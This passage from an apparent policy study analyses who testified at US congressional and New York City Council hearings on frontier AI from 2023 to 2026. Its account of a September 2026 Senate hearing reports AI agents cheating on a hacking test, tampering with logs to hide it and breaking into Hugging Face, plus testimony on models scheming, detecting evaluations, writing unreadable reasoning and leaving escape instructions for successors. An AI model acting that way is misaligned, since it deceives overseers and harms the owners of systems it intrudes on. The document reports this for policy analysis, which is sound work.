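Interest groups compete for seats too. Dye, citing a 1995 study by Kevin Leyden, writes that groups treat an invitation to testify as a sign of their standing in a policy debate. Leyden studied a small selection of hearings from a limited period, but his point helps to explain why chairs rarely have trouble filling a panel. It also means that organisations that gain from appearing will volunteer, while chairs have to seek out specialists who gain nothing from it.

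### What to expect of panels on frontier AI

Most hearings on frontier AI have had no bill before them. Such hearings attract both corporations and researchers, so by these findings many company witnesses would be normal. If the House Committee on Energy and Commerce holds a hearing on the FRONTIER Act, the panel will probably shift towards trade associations, unions and membership groups. The environmental research suggests that specialist safety organisations could also gain seats at that stage.

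Dye's results predict that academics' share of AI panels peaked around 2023 and then fell as think tanks and agencies caught up on the subject. Such a fall would be a normal stage in the life of an issue, even if it looked like better-funded witnesses were displacing academics. A new development that makes part of the subject unfamiliar again, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, could bring outside researchers back.

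Dye's theory may fit AI poorly in one respect, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is held inside the companies that build them, and university researchers often cannot study the newest systems in the same detail. Company employees may have been the first to know about a new danger. A committee looking for early expertise on frontier AI might therefore invite company staff, former staff or nonprofit testers, where it would have invited professors on another subject.

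A change of majority matters partly through arithmetic. Suppose that Democrats give 60 per cent of their invitations to critics of the AI industry and Republicans give 20 per cent of theirs. These figures are invented. With three majority witnesses and one minority witness, critics would hold this share of the seats under a Republican chair:

(3 × 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.30

Under a Democratic chair the share would be 0.50, even though neither party's views had changed. This suggests a test of the claim that safety voices lost ground after 2024. The Senate changed from Democratic to Republican control in January 2025, while the House stayed Republican. If the change of majority caused the decline, the decline should be much clearer in the Senate.

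Divided government should have had a smaller effect. The House had a Republican majority under a Democratic president in 2023–24 and under a Republican one in 2025–26, so on the earlier evidence it should have heard slightly more officials and slightly fewer researchers in the second period. The pattern should reverse in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and Trump will still be president. But a difference of two percentage points is only two witnesses across 25 AI hearings with four witnesses each, which is too few to detect. Any large swing in the witness lists must therefore have some other cause.

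Investigations may have the opposite effect, bringing in more officials as witnesses. Investigative hearings on the executive branch are more common under divided government, and Ban and colleagues did not include them in their tests. Democratic chairs who want fewer Trump officials to advise them on AI bills may still summon more of them to explain decisions such as chip export licences.

### When a witness refuses

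Most people invited to testify are glad to come, and a committee can subpoena those who refuse. Many House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while most Senate committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. If the witness still refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take a long time. So chairs often settle for another witness or an empty seat, as Hawley did when Sam Altman stayed away from his September hearing.

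New York City's council took a tougher approach that same month. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had talked about strengthening the council's oversight powers, but City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that she had not issued a subpoena in eight months in office. Between 15 and 17 September she wrote to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to take part in a hearing on AI safety. SpaceXAI was formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with xAI.

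Only Meta agreed when asked. Google and Anthropic declined by the council's deadline of 25 September (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). Menin then authorised subpoenas for the four companies that had not agreed, to be sent on Monday morning. OpenAI and Google accepted on Sunday, and Anthropic accepted late that night. SpaceXAI did not answer, so on 28 September the council served it with a subpoena, the first Menin had issued (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*).

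The timing is strong evidence that the threat worked, since three companies changed their position within three days and nothing else about the invitation had changed. OpenAI accepted the council's invitation on 27 September, while Altman did not attend Hawley's hearing three days later. But Hawley wanted Altman in person and, by OpenAI's account, gave him five days' notice, whereas the council gave the companies more than two weeks and let them choose whom to send.

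None of the companies sent its chief executive. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta sent officials who work on policy. Meta had promised a member of its senior leadership and sent its director of AI policy and legislation.

On 5 October they testified under oath to the full 51-member council in a hearing that lasted nearly ten hours. RTTNews (2026) reported that council members pressed the companies on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and that Google's witness, Alice Friend, backed a comprehensive federal framework. The best-known outside witnesses had worked at the laboratories: Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Alex Turner at Google DeepMind. Turner warned that misaligned AI, meaning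 AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could become a greater threat than China's AI ambitions. The presence of these former employees supports the idea that early expertise on frontier AI comes from inside the companies.

SpaceXAI wrote in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and the city began to pursue legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin threatened to ask the state Supreme Court, a trial court in New York, to enforce the subpoena. Eleven days after the main hearing, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceXAI government affairs manager, testified by video to the council's technology committee.

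Castillo Madrid appeared alongside Devin Kim, a former employee who said the company had fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Kim told the committee that only three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Castillo Madrid said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations. Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable". Castillo Madrid's answer shows how little an oath can do when a company picks the witness, because a witness who does not know the facts can answer truthfully and reveal nothing.

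The council had ten AI bills under consideration, so it had a stronger reason to insist on answers than a committee with no bill. Menin also introduced a measure around the time of the hearings to give whistleblowers a share of any penalties AI companies paid for breaking the law. She had said before the first hearing that whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard", so the testimony probably did not give her the idea.

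Democratic chairs in Congress will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, and they can name a particular executive instead of letting the company choose. The House Democrats' August letter asked for the chief executives. A chief executive can make commitments for the company, which a policy director usually cannot, but may know less than someone like Graham about how its models behave in tests. A committee with room for only one witness from each company will have to decide whether it needs commitments or technical knowledge more.

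## Who testified on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A common account is that Congress listened to AI safety researchers in 2023 and then, once Republicans controlled both chambers, to company executives and security specialists. This account can be checked against the witness lists, but the result depends partly on which hearings count and how to classify people with more than one role, such as Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who has also co-founded a company.

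### Which hearings count

The table below covers public congressional hearings mainly about general-purpose AI models, including their dangers, how to regulate them and who would lead in building them. Including only hearings about danger would bias the test. A chair who wants to hear from executives is likely to choose a subject such as winning a race with China, so many of the panels that had no safety researchers would be left out.

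The rule excludes hearings on particular uses of AI or on its economic effects. Two examples are the House Science Committee's session of 1 December 2026 on how AI improves American lives and a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing of 3 March 2026 on safety, productivity and care, where Shelton represented a robot maker (*Less Hype, More Help*, 2026). The rule also excludes Jensen Huang's hearing on 3 December 2026 because senators questioned him about chips and espionage.

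It is less clear whether the Senate Banking Committee's hearing of 11 June 2026 counts as a hearing on frontier AI. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, argued for export controls to preserve America's lead over China, an issue that bears directly on frontier models. But Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, reviewed studies of AI's effects on work. A third witness, Sarah Myers West, discussed the industry's risks to the economy and the public, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

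This section also does not count the Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing of 10 September 2025 on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a frontier AI hearing, because the plan covers the whole industry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025), the official record, lists 15 senators as present. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

None of the witnesses named here is a safety researcher, so a looser rule would probably make safety researchers look even scarcer in 2025 and early 2026.

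### The witnesses

Each witness in the table has one code, based on the person's employer or main work at the time:

- Industry (I) covers companies that build AI or supply its chips and computing power, their investors, and business associations.
- Safety research (R) covers people whose main work is studying or testing the dangers of advanced AI.
- Security (S) covers national security and cybersecurity specialists, including those at cybersecurity companies.
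- Other academic (A) covers university staff who work mainly on other subjects.
- Civil society (C) covers advocacy groups and think tanks.
- Government (G) covers serving officials.

Anyone employed by an AI company counts as industry, even if they work on safety. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, count as safety researchers because by 2023 both had made the dangers of advanced AI a main subject of their work.

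| Date | Committee (majority) | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee (D) | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, OpenAI (I); Christina Montgomery, IBM (I); Gary Marcus, New York University (A) |
| 25 July 2023 | Same (D) | Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (I); Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal and Mila (R); Stuart Russell, Berkeley (R) |
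| 12 September 2023 | Same (D) | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally, Nvidia (I); Brad Smith, Microsoft (I); Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University (A) |
| 10 January 2024* | Same (D) | The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey, News Media Alliance; Jeff Jarvis, City University of New York; Curtis LeGeyt, National Association of Broadcasters; Roger Lynch, Condé Nast |
| 16 April 2024* | Same (D) | Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan, New Hampshire secretary of state; Zohaib Ahmed, Resemble AI; Ben Colman, Reality Defender; Rijul Gupta, Deep Media |
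| 17 September 2024 | Same (D) | Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Georgetown, formerly on OpenAI's board (A); Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face, formerly Google (I); William Saunders, formerly OpenAI (R); David Evan Harris, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (C) |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce (R) | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman, OpenAI (I); Lisa Su, AMD (I); Michael Intrator, CoreWeave (I); Brad Smith, Microsoft (I) |
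| 21 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, commerce subcommittee (R) | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute (C); Sean Heather, US Chamber of Commerce (I); Marc Bhargava, General Catalyst (I); Amba Kak, AI Now Institute (C) |
| 25 June 2025 | House select committee on China (R) | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Jack Clark, Anthropic (I); Mark Beall, AI Policy Network (C); Thomas Mahnken, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (S) |
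| 17 September 2025† | House Oversight, cybersecurity subcommittee (R) | Shaping Tomorrow | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution (C), among others |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee (R) | The AI Security Landscape | Sandra Joyce, Google (I); Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum (I); Jack Cable, Corridor Security (S); Matthew Guariglia, Electronic Frontier Foundation (C) |
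| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee (R) | Rogue AI | Chris Painter, METR (R); Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research (R); Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (R); Paul Ohm, Georgetown (A); Kurt Gaudette, Dragos (S) |

The two hearings marked with an asterisk fall outside the rule and have no codes, but they matter for comparison with earlier research because they belong to the Judiciary series. The counts also leave out the hearing marked with a dagger, because the table does not give its full panel. Nicol Turner Lee testified at that hearing for Brookings, a think tank (Turner Lee, 2025).

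For the same reason, the table and the counts omit a joint session of two House Homeland Security subcommittees on 17 December 2025. Royal Hansen of Google testified there, and wrote in his statement that an internal team constantly attacks the company's Gemini model to find its weaknesses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

That leaves nine hearings and 33 appearances. Altman and Smith each count twice.

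| Period | Witnesses | Industry | Safety research | Security | Other academic | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

No government officials testified at these hearings, which is unusual for Congress. This is probably because there is no federal law on frontier models for an agency to carry out.

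### Witnesses with two roles

How to classify many of the witnesses is debatable. Marcus and Bengio have founded AI companies. Toner, Saunders and Harris (formerly of Meta) no longer worked for a technology company in September 2024, but the subcommittee invited them to speak as insiders. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Jack Cable and Kurt Gaudette work for cybersecurity companies. Counting all of them as industry gives the highest plausible figure for that group.

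The size of the safety category also depends on who is counted. The widest count adds Toner, who has written widely on AI risk; Mitchell, a specialist in AI ethics; Beall, whose group campaigns on the dangers of highly advanced AI; and Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI developers founded and fund to work on the safety of their models. The narrowest count includes only staff of research groups that are devoted to AI risk and independent of companies and universities.

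| Year | Witnesses | Industry, main coding | Industry, widest | Safety research, narrowest | Safety research, main coding | Safety research, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Under every coding, at most one witness in 11 was a safety researcher in 2025. It is much less certain that industry's share of witnesses rose. In the main coding, it went from 56 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2024 and 64 per cent in 2025. In the widest coding, it fell from 78 per cent in 2023 to 64 per cent in 2025, after reaching 100 per cent in 2024 on the basis of a single panel of former insiders.

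The witnesses in the narrowest safety column seem to have been of a different sort in 2026 than in 2023. Bengio and Russell, who testified in 2023, were professors reasoning about where the technology was heading. The three who testified in September 2026 ran independent groups, two of which test companies' models.

Classifying witnesses by employer also hides what they said. Amodei warned senators in July 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons, but he and his Anthropic colleague Clark both count as industry. Classifying by opinion would add them to the safety side, bringing it to three of nine witnesses in 2023 and two of 11 in 2025. But the count would then reflect which witnesses the coder agrees with.

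### Leach's count of the Senate Judiciary series

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the transcripts of all six Judiciary hearings, provides an independent check on the first half of the table. It concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The methods section reports that 21 people testified, but a later passage counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants.

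The appendix names all 21 witnesses, which supports the first total. The paper does not explain the figure of 16, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to it, since three hearings had three witnesses and three had four. Eight of the 21 are labelled only "tech industry". Adding Marcus and Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academia and industry, makes ten, which may be the source of the ten in the text. Mitchell, labelled as both ethics research and industry, would be the eleventh. Toner and Saunders, labelled as formerly in industry, bring the total to 13.

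Industry made up between 38 and 62 per cent of the witnesses, depending on the coding. It was clearly the largest group, but the witnesses were "overwhelmingly" from industry only under the broadest definition of industry, which still left eight of the 21 without an industry label.

Leach's total also includes company witnesses who had little to do with frontier models. Three of the eight, Ahmed, Colman and Gupta, ran start-ups that generate or detect synthetic voices and video, and they spoke about election deepfakes. In the four hearings that meet the table's rule, Leach labels five of the 13 witnesses as industry alone, which is again 38 per cent. The main coding has six because Mitchell is classified there by her employer.

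### How large the shift was

Safety researchers took three of the 13 witness seats in the counted hearings of 2023–24 and none of the 15 between May 2025 and June 2026. Industry's share rose from six of 13 to nine of 15. Think tanks and advocacy groups went from one seat to four, and security specialists from none to two.

Chance could produce such a gap. If every seat had independently gone to a safety researcher with probability 3/13, the chance of 15 seats in a row without one would be:

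(10/13)¹⁵ ≈ 0.02

That figure exaggerates the evidence because chairs choose whole panels. Two of the four panels in 2023–24 included a safety researcher. At that rate, the chance of four panels in a row without one is:

(1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.06

A gap of that size is suggestive at best, and one different invitation could have closed it.

The apparent rise of security witnesses depends even more on the choice of baseline, since Judiciary deals mainly with law and rights. Other committees were already treating AI as a security problem. On 19 September 2023, while Democrats held the Senate, a Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing titled *Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2023).

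Washington remained interested in advanced AI in 2025. While Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described official attention to the subject as more grounded and action-oriented than in spring 2023. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Members of Congress discussed powerful AI at hearings where no safety researcher testified.

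### Why safety researchers left and came back

The change of majority is the simplest explanation. The only Senate panel counted for 2025, under the new Republican majority, consisted of four executives. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) includes a photograph of them at the Commerce Committee.

The comparison with the House, which stayed Republican throughout, rests on little evidence. In June 2023 the House Science Committee heard testimony on AI research and the national interest from the heads of Hugging Face and the RAND Corporation, a venture capitalist, and two university researchers. RAND's Jason Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks for years, so the panel had one safety researcher if he is counted as one, and otherwise none. The House panels of 2025 had none, and a difference of at most one person is too small to support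 much of a conclusion.

Republican control does not always keep safety researchers from testifying. A Republican chair called the hearing of 30 September 2026 under a Republican majority and gave them three of the five witness seats. Party control may still make them less likely to be invited.

The senators in charge are a better guide than their party to whether safety researchers testified. Richard Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary series of 2023–24 with Josh Hawley as ranking member, and in 2026 Hawley chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing, in which Blumenthal took part. Blumenthal or Hawley led every counted panel that included a safety researcher. Hawley's move from ranking member of one subcommittee to chair of another explains the safety researchers' return at least as well as any change in the Republican Party.

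Committee habits could also explain part of the 2025 gap. The Judiciary subcommittee had considered rules and accountability, but in 2025 the subject moved to Commerce, to Energy and Commerce, and to the China committee, which care more about industry and foreign competition. Habit cannot explain the September 2026 hearing, though, because a disaster management subcommittee has no tradition of inviting AI researchers.

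A hearing's topic explains more about who testified. "Winning the AI Race" was a subject for people who build AI, and the Commerce Committee invited four of them. The June 2026 hearing on cybersecurity was mostly about what hostile people might do with AI, so a Google threat analyst was a natural choice. The House Homeland Security Committee's summary of the testimony stresses AI's value for defence, the lower barriers for attackers and Chinese attempts to copy American models.

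At the "Rogue AI" hearing, by contrast, the attackers were AI agents. METR had investigated the breach of Hugging Face, so its president could tell senators what the agents had done. In Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Hawley accuses OpenAI of redacting many important details. That complaint gave him, as chair, a practical reason to call outside investigators.

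Both 2026 hearings dealt with frontier models under the same majority, but security was the only category their panels shared. Some safety research still reached the June hearing. Meserole (2026) argued in written testimony that the newest models reflected a long-term trend rather than a sudden jump. His evidence was a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year. He cited the forecast in a footnote. Hobbhahn, who wrote it with three others, testified to the Senate almost four months later.

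The next scheduled hearing also suggests that topic and committee influence who testifies. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists a session for 10 December 2026 on frontier AI, encryption risks and America's readiness for a major incident. The witnesses are due to come from the security companies Dragos and Armadin, an industrial security coalition, and the AI Now Institute. If the panel does not change, it will have no safety researcher, even after the alarm of September, and safety researchers' return to Congress will still be limited to one chair's hearing.

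The chair chooses the topic, so it is hard to separate their effects on who testifies. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have led someone to hold a hearing on escaped agents, but another chair could have treated it as an ordinary cybersecurity failure and invited different witnesses.

A fourth explanation is that the companies had less reason to attend. In May 2025 the hearing was about helping them compete, but by the summer of 2026 members wanted to question them about their failures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that House Democrats asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Altman declined Hawley's invitation for September, and in New York three of the companies appeared only after being threatened with subpoenas.

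Industry's reluctance to testify can explain why it was absent on 30 September, but not why safety researchers were there. If Altman had joined the panel, safety researchers would still have held three of the six seats and industry one.

The companies also reached Congress outside hearings. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties and both chambers. The day before the hearing, AI executives met privately with Donald Trump and Mike Johnson. Safety researchers had private access too. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers at the briefing Sanders planned for 16 September. All three are known for warning about advanced AI. Witness lists omit all such meetings, and the public record doesn't show which side had more of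 them.

Finally, the gap may partly reflect the fall in academic witnesses that Dye's work predicted as the subject aged. Four of the nine witnesses in 2023 worked mainly for universities, but none of the 11 in 2025 did, while the number from think tanks and advocacy groups rose from none to three. Safety researchers may have been absent in 2025 largely because most of those Congress knew were professors. The attack on Hugging Face then made part of the subject new again, which could explain why outside specialists returned, though they now came from independent groups.

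### The testimony of 30 September 2026

The five witnesses testified under oath, and three of them worked on the dangers of advanced AI. On Ban and colleagues' measure of variety, applied to the six categories here, the panel scores 0.56, compared with 0.63 for the June panel and zero for the all-executive panel of May 2025. Most of the disagreement in September came from senators. The panel included no one from a frontier developer, and LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would advance beyond their developers' control.

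Chris Painter described the July attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide this by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He called the Hugging Face attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal".

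Painter's account was the strongest evidence that day because it came from an investigation of events that had already happened. He added that agents now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that they work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Krishnan, Painter called for public reporting on incidents, on what frontier models can do and on how well safeguards work.

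Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for "scheming", or knowingly deceiving people while pursuing their own goals. He said researchers already see such behaviour, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can hide their intentions. He thinks AI companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, while the tools for monitoring models are improving more slowly than the models. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

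Hobbhahn's main proposal was to require embedded evaluations, in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. This would address a weakness of ordinary testing, which can miss problems that arise during training or when a company uses a model internally. He also wanted developers to keep each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, readable to people.

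Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He said other models could be trained to translate such reasoning, but called this "a very brittle solution". If he is right, the chain-of-thought requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because companies would have to restore readable reasoning that some models have already begun to lose.

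Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI had included forecasting AI's future, gave the most alarming testimony. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both want to automate the rest of AI research. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. If they did, he said, they would run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and the humans in charge would be like a company's board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations.

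He gave three reasons why misaligned AI would become harder to detect:

- Models increasingly know when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour in a test reveals little about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.
- Their growing skill at hacking could let them destroy the evidence of their own misconduct.

The agents in the July attack had apparently undergone some alignment training, which is meant to give a model the goals its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. This supports the first reason, though one incident cannot show how often such tests fail. Kokotajlo presented the 50 per cent figure as a guess.

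The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much greater transparency. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He wanted independent outsiders to see incident logs and learn how companies divide their computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. This would also help senators judge testimony like Painter's, since METR's findings depended on what OpenAI let it see.

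The second was to slow the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 per cent. The freed capacity could go to customers and to safety research. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse, so he called for the government to intervene. He suggested checking any promise to slow down by measuring whether progress towards automated research at the two companies had slowed.

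Paul Ohm, a law professor, said that people harmed by an AI agent can already sue under state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws are a worse fit, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent and legislators wrote those laws with human offenders in mind. He suggested amending the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so that victims could sue developers and users of AI agents. He also proposed strict liability for deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure.

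A lawsuit filed the day before the hearing raised some of the same questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, under the state's computer-access law. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Ohm told Liu that existing laws might well cover the incident, but that "a lot of confusing case law" would follow without a clearer statute.

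Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, described the more familiar danger of people using AI to attack other people. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", though not necessarily creating new ways to break into industrial equipment. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed an attacker towards the network that ran the physical equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

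His example shows that some defences are cheap, but many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. He wanted Congress to update the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. Neither change would do much about agents that escape from a developer's own tests.

Senators then argued over whether stricter safeguards would let China move ahead. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst predicted that China would not pause even if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American companies could also slow China's frontier AI. None of the five witnesses was a China specialist, so the hearing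 could do little to settle the question.

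## Whether hearings changed how Congress describes AI risk

A change in how members of Congress describe AI can matter even when no law follows, because it affects which remedies they consider and which committee seems the natural one to handle them. Witness lists don't show whether members described AI differently after a hearing. Between 2023 and 2025, the focus of the most prominent Senate hearings shifted from writing rules for AI to winning a race with China. In September 2026, one such hearing focused on liability and escaped AI agents. The hearings reflect these changes, but there is much less evidence that they caused them.

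### Policy images and frames

In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a policy image is the way people commonly describe and judge a problem, combining facts with a favourable or unfavourable tone. People first associated nuclear power with cheap electricity and scientific progress, and later with accidents and radioactive waste, although reactors worked on the same principles throughout.

Individual speakers promote an image by framing. In a widely used 1993 definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A senator who calls an AI agent a "product" does much of this with one word, because products have makers who can be careless, and courts already have ways to hold careless makers liable.

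The hearings have presented five competing images of AI. The table lists the remedies and committees that most easily fit each one.

| Image of AI | Main danger | Remedies that fit | Committees that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race with China | America falls behind | Fewer rules, more chips and electricity, export controls | Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking, the House China committee |
| A product that can be defective | Companies release AI carelessly | Lawsuits, safety tests, recalls | Judiciary, House Energy and Commerce |
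| A national security threat | Hostile states and criminals use AI | Cyber defence, shared intelligence, limits on access | Homeland Security, Armed Services, Intelligence |
| A system that may escape control | Developers cannot direct or stop their own models | Independent testing, incident reports, limits on automated research | No obvious committee |
| A source of present harm | People lose jobs, privacy or fair treatment | Privacy, civil rights and labour law | Judiciary, the labour committees |

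The July attack on Hugging Face fits several descriptions of AI risk. Hawley compared it to the kind of failure that leads to recalls or lawsuits in other industries, according to Krishnan. A member worried about national security could cite it as proof that American networks need better defences. One worried about loss of control would point to the agents' attempts to hide what they had done, and one worried about China might fear that Congress would overreact and slow American companies.

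Members often combine images. The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) quotes Hawley's letter to Sam Altman of 9 September, which used four of the five images in three questions. Hawley asked what would happen if agents hacked banks and utilities, how to protect Americans' personal data, and who would be liable when AI "goes rogue". The title of his September hearing, listed on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page, also linked a fear about loss of control to homeland security, which his parent committee already covered.

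### What participants took for granted in 2023 and 2024

Leach's study of the six Judiciary hearings, which provided a check on the witness counts, was mainly about how the participants talked. Leach reviewed 15 hours of recorded testimony, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes while writing memos about which understandings of AI the participants shared.

The coding drew on Steven Lukes's argument that power includes shaping what people believe to be in their interest, and on Langdon Winner's argument that general beliefs about technology affect how societies govern new machines. One of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When farm workers' representatives sued the university, many people dismissed them as opponents of progress.

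The first of three shared understandings Leach found was that AI has tremendous potential benefits. Altman told senators that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, though he added that current systems could not do so yet. Leach argues that senators repeated such promises without the qualifications. In July 2023, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer. Stuart Russell valued artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future". Leach treats this as another promise, but Russell, a safety researcher, may have been explaining why companies would find it hard to stop.

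The second understanding was that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's William Dally said in September 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach worries that senators who think AI is unstoppable will not consider limiting it.

Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media warned senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist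 Party's values. He wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. The idea of a race with China was therefore already present in hearings that Democrats ran.

The quotations show that senators and executives shared these ideas, but are weaker evidence that senators got them from the executives at the hearings. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said in May 2023 that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", four months before Dally used the metaphor. Leach also quotes Dick Durbin, then chair of the full Judiciary Committee, on AI's "enormous" potential. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he said this in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Durbin's next sentence, which Leach leaves out, was "And then, of course, the danger, and it's profound, as well."

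Blumenthal doubted a pause but still supported regulation. In May he had proposed requiring companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and banning the riskiest uses. In September, just after he and Hawley had announced a framework for a bill, he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

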